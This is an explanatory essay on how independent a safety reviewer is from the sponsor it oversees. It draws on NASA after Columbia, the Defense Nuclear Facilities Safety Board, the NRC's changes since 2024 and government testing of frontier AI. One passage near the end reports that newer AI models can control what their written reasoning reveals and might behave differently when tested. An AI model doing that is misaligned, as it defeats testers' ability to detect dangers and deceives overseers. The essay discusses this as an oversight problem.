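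Outside reviewers cost the least. A sponsor can bring in three professors for a day and show them whatever they ask for, which delays the research by a few weeks. But in a small field, most of the professors who understand the experiment have received funding from the sponsor or hope to. The sponsor can also ignore the reviewers' advice, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it approved the Detroit reactor.

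A safety office inside the sponsor has the best access, because its staff can attend the meetings where problems first come up. It can borrow the sponsor's experts and adds little delay if it joins a project early. However, it depends on the sponsor's leaders for its budget and for support in any dispute.

A review body that serves several funders gains experience that none of them could get alone. If five agencies each had four proposals for very dangerous research a year, it would see 20. But agencies have to wait their turn (the new US review body has 90 days for a review, where practicable), and the reviewers know each agency's laboratories less well than its own reviewers would.

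An outside board that only advises need not delay the sponsor's work, which can continue while the board investigates. But the board needs its own experts, and it must get its information from the organization it criticizes.

Giving the reviewer binding power is the most burdensome option. Projects must wait for permission, which can take up to 120 days under the Risky Research Review Act, and the reviewing agency needs enough experts to make decisions and defend them. The sponsor's staff may also become guarded, because anything they volunteer could become a reason to refuse the project.

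A government can add auditors to any of these arrangements. Auditors check decisions afterwards, so they cause no delay, and they can look at proposals that nobody referred for review. But they can't stop a project, and the sponsor may ignore them. In 1990 GAO warned that NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to oversee. NASA had still not changed this in 2003, when it lost the space shuttle Columbia.

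### Why the Columbia investigators wanted a separate technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers refused. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) pointed out that the engineers then had to prove the damage was dangerous without the pictures that might have shown it.

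The investigators blamed both the foam and the way NASA was organized. The shuttle program was responsible for its own schedule and costs, but it also controlled the technical requirements and could waive them. A manager with a launch date to meet could therefore waive a requirement that stood in the way. By 2003 there were waivers for 3,233 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and more than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

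NASA had tried to fix this before. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress ordered separate safety offices, but their funding came from the programs they oversaw. After the Challenger explosion in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority or control of the money for safety work at NASA's centers. During Columbia's final flight, the safety staff at the key meetings were largely silent.

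The investigators compared NASA with organizations that they thought handled danger better. Managers in the Navy's submarine safety program cannot change a safety requirement without approval from the separate bodies that set and verify it. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch, reported a launch failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

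These comparisons are weak evidence. The Air Force and commercial companies may have flown different rockets and spent different amounts on them, so the gap does not measure the effect of independent checking. Naval Reactors also designs and develops the reactors whose safety it controls, so its record is partly evidence that an organization can enforce safety in its own work when it has strong technical leadership and a director who serves at least eight years.

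The investigators recommended an independent authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

### What NASA built and how it has worked

NASA placed an Independent Technical Authority in its chief engineer's office, outside the shuttle program's chain of command. It also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does its own testing and analysis. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), a panel that checked NASA's progress before the next launch, judged that NASA had met the intent of the recommendations on management. The panel reasoned that an authority free of the program's budget and schedule pressures could act as a check on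 waivers.

That verdict was mostly about the authority's design. There was little performance to judge, because the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had asked NASA to produce only a detailed plan for the authority before shuttles flew again. Some panel members were also less satisfied and criticized NASA's work in an annex, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*.

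A harder test came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come loose again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely, but one safe flight is almost no evidence of whether Griffin was right. Still, the objections had reached the top of NASA, and Griffin had to reject them openly.

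NASA later gave all its major programs technical authorities for engineering, safety and health. In June 2024, several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Managers from NASA's crew program and Boeing wanted to bring the astronauts home in it. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes NASA's investigators, who found that the technical authorities and other NASA staff felt the program "undervalued or ignored" their input, and that officials above the program had to intervene to get more analysis. NASA brought the capsule back empty that September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX one in March 2025.

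NASA had an institutional interest in Starliner because it wanted two companies able to carry its astronauts. Aerospace America reported that this goal sometimes overrode technical concerns. The outcome was still better than in 2003, when engineers' worried emails never reached the team managing Columbia's flight. It is unclear how much credit the technical authorities deserve, because in 2024 NASA also had another spacecraft available, which made caution much easier.

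The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after the 1967 fire, still listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges in its 2025 report. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, the panel said that technical authority needs adequate resources and committed leaders as well as independence from cost and schedule. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that NASA expected its workforce to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. The panel also criticized NASA for not declaring a mishap during the Starliner flight, which left staff confused about who could decide what.

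### A board that the Energy Department must answer

After the Atomic Energy Commission was split, the agency that owned the nuclear weapons plants, now the Energy Department, continued to judge their safety itself. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor the plants from outside the department. The president appoints the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them. The sites it oversees include the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons.

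The safety board can examine safety standards, investigate accidents and worrying practices, analyze the design of new plants and require reports from the Energy Secretary. It cannot fine anyone or shut anything down. Its main tool is a formal public recommendation, which the Secretary normally has 45 days to accept or reject in writing. If the Secretary rejects it, the board can repeat it, and the Secretary must then make a final decision and explain it to Congress.

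When a sponsor has to reply to its reviewer's advice, outsiders can challenge the reasons it gives. Under the P3CO framework, NIAID could have rejected the HHS group's advice without telling the public why. The Energy Secretary can also refuse the board's advice, and rejected its 2019 recommendation about the plants at Savannah River in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in weapons. But in 2023 the board required the department to report yearly on what it was doing to protect nearby workers from a severe accident, such as a fire after an earthquake.

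The board can also take up complaints that the department might prefer to handle quietly. After Pantex workers raised concerns about the quality of parts that keep nuclear explosives safe, the board investigated and in October 2025 identified 19 opportunities for improvement.

Nobody can say how many accidents the board has prevented, because there is no similar set of weapons plants without a board. The board reports that the department and its contractors cooperated fully with it for most of its first three decades.

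### The department's attempts to limit the board's access

The first serious dispute over access began in May 2018, when the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. Department officials told the board they intended to preserve its access. Congress was not reassured, and in the defense law for fiscal year 2020 it narrowed the grounds for refusal, so the Secretary may now deny access only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the information for their work. Congress also confirmed that the board may see internal deliberations, as long as it does not publish them.

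A provision of the same law later hurt the board. In most cases, it bars members from staying on after their terms expire, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. A retirement in early 2025 left two members, one short of the quorum of three, and Patricia Lee has been the only member since October 18, 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose the ability to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless the government filled the seats. In July 2026 Lee was still signing the board's reports alone. The department could therefore avoid new recommendations, and the duty to answer them, without any change in the law.

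Access then worsened. The board had no denials to report for the first half of 2025 and only delays for the second. For the first half of 2026, the DNFSB (2026) told Congress of eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history." The department had shut the board's staff out of regular safety calls, withheld schedules of hazardous experiments in Nevada, and refused to hand over the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex. The board could not complete a review of the electrical testers used on nuclear explosives at Pantex, where a stray current could be very dangerous.

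Several of the denials followed a memorandum of March 10, 2026, which the DNFSB (2026) attached to a letter of protest to the Secretary. In the memorandum, two senior department officials told site managers that if they thought a request might be outside the board's authority, they should not hand over the information and should send the request to headquarters for legal review.

The department has a reasonable argument on some points. The board is an adviser, and its authority covers only defense nuclear facilities, which are not the only buildings at a site such as the one in Nevada. The law also excludes the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions.

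But the memorandum left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the board any weapons information it needs for its work. It also barred the board from seeing draft safety standards, although the 2020 law gives the board prompt access to whatever "the Board considers necessary," which leaves little room for the department to decide instead. As in the referral problem, the sponsor's staff are choosing what the reviewer sees.

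The dispute was still going on in late November 2026, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on the documents and databases that the board could not obtain from the Nevada site. The board can complain to the Secretary and to Congress, but the plants keep running in the meantime. Binding power also helps a reviewer get information, because a company that withholds information from a regulator that issues licenses may not get its license.

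### Matching the separation to the conflict

Separating the reviewer further from the sponsor takes more money and time and reduces the reviewer's access, so more separation is not always better. The table gives the least separation that removes each source of conflict.

| Source of conflict | Least separation that removes it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer has a personal stake in the project. | Recusal, with a replacement who has no stake | Disclosure alone leaves the same person judging. |
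| Project managers must meet deadlines and budgets. | An inside safety office with its own money and sole power to grant exceptions | Managers can overrule an adviser or stop paying for one. |
| Reviewers work for the sponsor's department. | One body for several funders, whose members cannot judge their own department's projects | A few outside guests can be outvoted, and the sponsor chooses them. |
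| The sponsor's staff decide what to refer. | An outside body that sees every proposal | Good reviewers cannot judge what they never see. |
| The sponsor can quietly ignore advice. | An outside board whose public recommendations it must answer | Private advice leaves no record for others to challenge. |
| The sponsor's leaders want the project enough to accept public criticism. | An independent agency that must approve the project | The sponsor can answer a recommendation and go ahead anyway. |
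| The sponsor does not enforce safety conditions. | Independent inspectors who can stop the work | The sponsor can ignore an inspector who only reports. |
| Nearly all the experts want the field to grow. | None | An independent agency would hire the same experts, so it also needs people from other fields. |

Auditors make each of these conflicts easier to detect but do not remove any. Most sponsors have several conflicts at once, and fixing one may leave another in place.

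### A worked choice for a small, very dangerous program

Suppose a health agency plans six experiments a year on viruses that could start a pandemic, each of which would bring $10 million in benefits. Four are like the safer experiment in the earlier example and would each have a net gain of $8 million. The other two are like the riskier one and would each have a net loss of $10 million. Like the lenient agency in that example, this one would approve all six.

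Refusing the two riskier experiments would make society $20 million a year better off. A safety office inside the agency might stop both, but only if the agency's head, who wants the results, allowed it. If the agency followed an outside board's advice half the time, the board would stop one riskier experiment a year on average, for a gain of $10 million. A careful reviewer with binding power would stop both, for the full gain of $20 million.

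Suppose either outside reviewer needs 15 staff at $250,000 each, or $3.75 million a year. Binding review also delays the four safer experiments by about three months. If an experiment loses a tenth of its benefit for each year of delay, this costs another $1 million. The net gain is about $15 million if the reviewer's decisions are binding and about $6 million if it can only advise.

Binding power is the better choice here only if the reviewer is not too cautious. If the reviewer also refused two of the safer experiments, society would lose $16 million, and the net gain would disappear. The law should therefore require the reviewer to weigh benefits as well as risks.

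Fifteen people are also a lot for six proposals a year. The government could save money by giving the job to an existing regulator that has biosafety experts and is outside the health agency's department. The agency's scientists could still help researchers design safer experiments early on and explain the work to the regulator, but they would have no vote.

There are so few proposals that the regulator can review all of them, so nobody in the program has to decide which ones to refer. The regulator should choose its own reviewers, including some from outside virology, and the time limit for its review should start only when the agency has handed over all the documents. Its inspectors should be able to stop an experiment that breaks the conditions of its approval. The agency could still avoid review by classifying a dangerous experiment as part of another program, so an outside auditor should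 check a sample of its other projects every year.

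## Keeping a separate reviewer independent over time

A regulator outside the sponsor's department, like the one in the virus example, may not stay independent. Even if the law that created it doesn't change, political leaders who want the sponsor's projects to succeed can gain control over its members, budget and rules. The table lists six common ways a separate reviewer loses its independence.

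| Route | Warning sign | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | New members come mainly from the sponsor, or seats stay empty for months. | Staggered terms, required expertise and approval by the legislature |
| Dismissal | A member is out of a job soon after disagreeing with the government, and nobody has alleged misconduct. | A law that allows dismissal only for stated causes |
| Budget | Money for inspections falls while the number of projects rises. | Funding for several years at a time, which the sponsor cannot touch |
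| Clearance of rules | Drafts wait for months at a higher office, or change there without explanation. | A deadline for clearance, and publication of every change |
| Reliance on the sponsor for data and staff | The reviewer stops repeating the sponsor's tests, or hires its senior staff from the sponsor. | A separate research budget and a legal right to raw data |
| Closeness to the industry | Reviewers often leave for companies whose projects they approved. | Waiting periods before such moves, and public records of meetings |

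Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A seat may be empty because the Senate is slow, and the sponsor's former lawyer may be the best candidate for a job. Several signs at once are harder to explain away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created so that the same agency would not both promote and regulate nuclear power, has shown most of them since 2025.

### How the NRC has changed since 2024

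Congress made the first change with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new statement also had to be consistent with the NRC's existing duty to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection, according to the text in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Updating NRC Mission Statement* (2025). NRC staff concluded that the agency was still an independent regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power. In January 2025, the NRC adopted a statement that commits it to protecting the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC, 2025).

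President Trump made the next changes in a February 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025). It requires independent agencies to send all significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. It lets the White House budget director stop an agency from spending money on particular activities, where the law permits. It also forbids employees to take a legal position that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's, unless one of them authorizes it.

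Camacho (2026) reported in *How the NRC lost its independence* that, in practice, the public sees a draft NRC rule only after the agency and the White House agree on it, and the president settles any disagreement. This can delay rules that the industry wants. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion reactors in May 2025, but it was still at the White House in February 2026.

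A second order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, May 2025), applied only to the NRC. It required the NRC to cut staff, rewrite its regulations, decide on any new reactor within 18 months, and cap the total it charges each applicant in hourly fees for a review. If the cap covered 20,000 hours of work and an unusual design needed 25,000, the NRC would get no fees for the last 5,000 hours, so it would have a financial reason to stop asking questions.

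Three weeks later, on June 13, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House alleged none of these and said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Hanson called the dismissal illegal but did not challenge it, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026).

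Some people who stood to gain from faster licensing also objected. According to Energy Central, the American Nuclear Society, which represents nuclear professionals, said that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. A company that spends billions of dollars on a plant wants a license that won't be overturned in court or after the next election.

The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, has also gained influence over the NRC. The NRC's new general counsel came from the department and sits with one of its legal advisers on a committee that recommends changes to the NRC's rules. Three NRC or other federal officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC now makes major decisions only with the consent of the department or the White House. Two Energy Department officials replied that the administration's representative at the NRC had never told commissioners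 how to vote on a specific matter. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Congress in April 2026 that the agency was not under attack (Portuondo, 2026, *‘Not under attack’*).

Outsiders cannot check the anonymous claims, but they can read the rules the NRC has issued since. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly its most consequential in a generation. According to Rowe (2026), in *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation as low as possible*, the NRC also proposed to stop requiring plants to keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable," though it said the public would still be adequately protected. The Energy Department had dropped its own version of this requirement in January, and said it did so to advance its talks with the NRC about relaxing the standard.

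In October the NRC made it easier to license commercial reactors whose designs the Energy Department or the military had already authorized for demonstration. Trump's order had told the NRC to look only at new risks in such cases, but the final rule requires applicants to show how the earlier authorization satisfies the NRC's requirements and to account for any differences in design, site or hazards. After receiving 136 comments, the NRC also clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

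But much of the evidence will now come from the Energy Department, which wants the reactors to succeed. In September 2025 the NRC's previous chairman, David Wright, told senators that a department lawyer had expected the NRC to "rubber-stamp" such designs, and that he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting said Wright had misdescribed a proposal for the two agencies to review designs at the same time. How the NRC acts when it disagrees with the department's analysis of a real reactor matters more than this dispute.

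In November the NRC narrowed the job of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose experts had warned about the Detroit breeder reactor in 1956. The committee will now concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions. Its chairman supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This may be a sensible use of experts' limited time. But somebody has to decide which designs are new enough for the committee to review, and referral raised the same problem in the P3CO reviews.

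### Whether the NRC was too cautious

Reformers say the old NRC was independent but bad at its job. Trump's May order pointed out that companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since then have entered commercial operation. The order said the NRC had tried to protect people from the most remote risks while ignoring how this hurt the country. If a regulator blocks a nuclear plant and a utility burns coal instead, people breathe the pollution. The order also noted that the NRC charges by the hour, so slow reviews bring it more money.

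This argument has some merit. NRC staff had said that the agency had no legal authority to weigh social costs and benefits, and a regulator that ignores benefits can be too cautious, as in the earlier example.

The reactor count is weaker evidence. According to the order itself, companies have not finished every reactor the NRC approved, so permission cannot have been the only obstacle. Safety advocates blame cheap natural gas and a lack of financing. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Camacho that the overhaul was an experiment to find out whether regulation was the problem. Reformers can answer that strict rules made even the approved plants too expensive. To separate these explanations, someone would have to estimate how much each rule added to a plant's cost and how much risk it removed.

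Critics also say the government is again combining the promotion of nuclear power with its regulation. The May order faulted the NRC for not "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy" and made "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission. It told the NRC to be guided by several national goals when rewriting its rules, including expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

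The critics are right about the order, but it is less clear that they are right about the ADVANCE Act. Congress can tell a regulator to consider what a rule costs without making it care how many reactors companies build. A regulator with a target for the size of the industry will find it harder to refuse a reactor. Congress could therefore correct excessive caution by changing the test the NRC applies, while keeping the Energy Department out of individual decisions.

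### How the Supreme Court ruled on dismissal

The US Constitution gives the president "the executive Power" and a duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Apart from impeachment, it does not mention how officials lose their jobs. In *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of some boards from dismissal without cause. Congress relied on that ruling when it created the NRC.

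The U.S. Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. The case began when Trump fired an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The majority reasoned that officials who carry out the law are using the president's power, so he must be able to dismiss them, and voters can then blame him if they use it badly. The majority also argued that a board free of the president is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more obedient to Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission's history supports this point, since the congressional committee that oversaw it kept pressing it to build reactors faster.

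The dissenters answered that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the founders had disagreed about dismissal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court had upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the distinct history of central banks. The dissenters asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception.

The ruling decides only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that similar protections at dozens of agencies now appear legally precarious. The NRC writes binding rules and enforces them against private companies, much as the FTC does, so its commissioners almost certainly have no such protection left. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), by the law professor Jud Mathews,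 concludes that this loss of protection raises the risk of a nuclear accident unless companies, insurers and Congress do more to prevent one.

### What the ruling means for a review board

A board that can forbid an experiment probably exercises executive power. The board in the Risky Research Review Act probably does too, so any limit on firing its members would be unlikely to survive a legal challenge. The justices left more room for offices whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature," especially if they help Congress do its work. Congress can therefore give a board binding power, and may be able to protect its members from being fired by the president, but it probably cannot do both.

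Staggered terms also protect a board less than they used to. One of the NRC's five seats normally comes open each June, so a president who took office in January would have had to wait about two and a half years for enough vacancies to replace a majority. Now he can dismiss all five commissioners in a day, although the Senate must still confirm their successors. In 2026 the administration fired all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, a major funder of research, according to a dismissed member quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*.

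A separate board can still correct for a funding agency's enthusiasm, because the director of NIH cannot fire the board's members and few experiments on viruses attract a president's attention. It offers much less protection when the president personally wants the project, as with new reactors.

Other countries are free to choose differently, because the ruling interprets only the US Constitution.

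### Safeguards that survive

Congress can still require a board to publish its reasons, including any dissent, before a project begins. A president can dismiss the dissenter afterwards, but the objection stays on the record. White House clearance weakens this safeguard if the public sees only the agreed version of a rule. A 1993 executive order already directs agencies to identify changes that the White House suggested. Any president can revoke that order, so Congress would do better to put the requirement in a statute.

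A fixed duty to report to the legislature can still produce reports when a board has lost nearly all its members, though it does not make the legislature act on them. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for example, was down to one member when it made its required report to Congress on the Energy Department's denials of access.

For outside audits, GAO is a safer choice than a department's inspector general, because GAO works for Congress and the president cannot dismiss its head. Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at HHS.

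A statutory right to data also stays in force, but the Energy Department's dispute with its safety board shows that a sponsor may ignore it. The right is more useful if the law forbids approval until the reviewer has the documents.

Courts can still overturn a decision that breaks the law. Since 2024, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading, so they need not accept an interpretation that the president imposes on the NRC's lawyers. The Regulatory Review warns that courts usually act only after the event and that judges are not experts in reactor safety. Judicial review also works better against too much caution than too little. A company whose reactor the NRC rejects can easily show the concrete injury that federal courts require, but people who face a slightly higher risk from a weak safety review may be unable to.

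Voting rules can also help, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority. Suppose a board has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and approving a project takes four of the five votes. If the law sets that threshold as a share of the members in office, the president can dismiss the two opponents and win approval with the remaining three votes. If the law always requires four votes, even when seats are empty, dismissing them blocks every approval, including for harmless projects, until the president fills at least one of the seats.

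## Judging governments that both promote and oversee frontier AI

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was created solely to regulate. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has ever had a regulator like that for frontier AI. The European Union's AI enforcer has strong legal powers, but it also promotes European AI. In all three places, the officials who test AI models work for an organization that also wants the industry to grow.

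### Who promotes, tests and restricts AI models

The table describes the arrangements in early December 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promotes AI? | The White House and the Commerce Department, among others | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The European Commission, partly through its AI Office |
| Who tests models? | A center in the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) for hacking ability | The AI Security Institute, in the same department | The AI Office |
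| Who can restrict them? | The Commerce Department, through export controls | The institute cannot. A general power would need an act of Parliament. | The Commission |
| To whom do these bodies answer? | The president, through department heads. The center's staff also report informally to White House officials. | The science secretary, who answers to Parliament | The commissioners, whose decisions companies can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice |
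| What money do the testers have? | $10 million a year for the center | About $80 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Why do developers cooperate? | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal duties, with a code of practice that most large developers have signed |

The Biden administration created the US center as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to test models and help protect American technology from burdensome foreign rules. In September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super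 Intelligence.

The US center's budget is about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If each tester costs $250,000 a year, as in the earlier example of virus reviewers, the US center can pay 40 people and the British institute about 320. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

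Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the leading role to agencies other than the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to trusted partners. The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security run this process and need only consult Commerce. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

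In October, Trump asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, which decides which models need a closer look. The official responsible for keeping the lead therefore has influence over that decision.

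In Britain, the department that runs the AI Security Institute also tries to attract AI companies and has a unit with up to £500 million to support British ones. In July 2025 the government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centers and technical cooperation with the institute. Officials who want a company to build data centers have a reason not to embarrass it. The institute also works with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, under agreements that don't let it stop them from releasing a model.

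The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department. Some of its staff enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, while others help European companies develop and adopt AI. The office relies less on companies' voluntary cooperation than the American and British testers do, because the act binds even companies that refused to sign the code of practice, such as Meta.

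### How well the pathogen and nuclear comparisons fit

NIH can stop an experiment by refusing to fund it. A government can rarely stop frontier AI work this way, because developers get most of their money from investors and customers. The government's conflict of interest comes instead from its promises of economic growth, its fear that a rival state will get ahead, its purchases of AI models, and any shares it owns in companies that profit from those models.

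The US government has all four interests. Trump's June order aims for "global AI dominance." The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US military announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts. The government has also owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since 2025.

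These interests can conflict. A government that wants growth may resist any delay, while one that buys a model for its own staff has a reason to want it thoroughly tested. The NSA protects government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so a model that is very good at hacking is both a threat and a useful tool to the agency.

The Atomic Energy Commission is therefore a closer match than NIH. It promoted a private industry, partly out of fear of foreign rivals, and made weapons with the technology it regulated. A commissioner who voted for the Detroit reactor worried about delaying an important program. An official who fears losing a race with China could reason the same way about an AI model.

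But the AEC had two advantages that AI testers lack. It could refuse a license, and it ran the laboratories that had developed the technology, so its experts knew at least as much as the companies. The leading experts on frontier models work for the developers. Even an AI reviewer completely independent of the government could depend on the companies for information, computing power and future jobs.

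A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, noted that developers already updated their models almost weekly. At that rate, a company might change a model four times during a 30-day review. Ball concluded that governments should oversee the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, instead of examining one model at a time.

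The pathogen case is a better comparison for referral. Under Trump's order, developers choose whether to ask if an unfinished model is covered, much as researchers and NIAID staff chose which proposals the HHS group saw. The most dangerous model could escape review because its developer never asked. Also, nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, once a developer publishes them, and the same is true of a published recipe for a virus.

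Neither case prepares a reviewer for a product that may behave differently when tested. A reactor doesn't run more safely because an inspector is watching. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models have become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when researchers ask them to. A model that did this without being asked could pass a test it should have failed.

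NIH and the AEC mostly reviewed research and reactors in the United States, whereas the European Commission oversees mainly American AI developers. A wish to promote European AI could therefore make the Commission too strict with American companies and too lenient with a European rival such as Mistral.

### Signs that promotion has weakened oversight

A change in a testing body's mandate matters more than a change of name, which is weak evidence of bias because the same staff may keep running the same tests. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would no longer focus on biased output or freedom of speech. This narrowed its mandate, but it continued to test for the most serious dangers, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks. The American instruction to guard against foreign regulation is more troubling because it gave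 a testing body a duty to defend the companies whose models it tests.

The US order also became milder before Trump signed it. An earlier draft included a request for 90 days' access to new models instead of 30, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had also postponed the signing in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). A shorter review costs companies less and may be long enough for automated tests of hacking ability, but it is probably too short to fix a serious flaw and then test the model again.

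The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the framework could miss dangers if major developers don't take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. If developers submitted 80% of dangerous models and testers found the danger in half of those, the government would identify 40% of the dangerous models. The framework gives it no power to stop the models it identifies.

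Outsiders can't check how the voluntary testing scheme works. Officials finished the framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the Commerce Department's center had also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

The most worrying sign is that the center has stopped publishing. Outsiders cannot see whether it is under pressure to be lenient or whether it is doing good work. It may have an innocent reason for stopping, such as a shortage of staff or the danger of publishing instructions for an attack. But the center could leave out dangerous details and still report which models it has tested and whether their developers have fixed the problems.

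The center's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. NIST's head now runs the center as well. NIST also helps promote AI. In August it announced that it had joined the Genesis Mission, the federal program to speed up science with AI (NIST 2026).

Reuters, citing The Information, then reported that three of the center's senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Some of the center's supporters told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or tone down the center's findings to please the industry.

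A test result is more likely to lead to action if it reaches someone with power, but that person can also suppress it more easily if nobody else receives it. Congress could get the benefit without the risk by requiring the center to send its findings to the White House and to congressional committees at the same time.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to as late as December 2027 to reduce the burden on business. In 2024 Britain's government promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. These delays are consistent with bias toward the industry, though governments also delay laws because the laws are hard to write or because technical standards are late.

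### Signs that overseers still act against the industry

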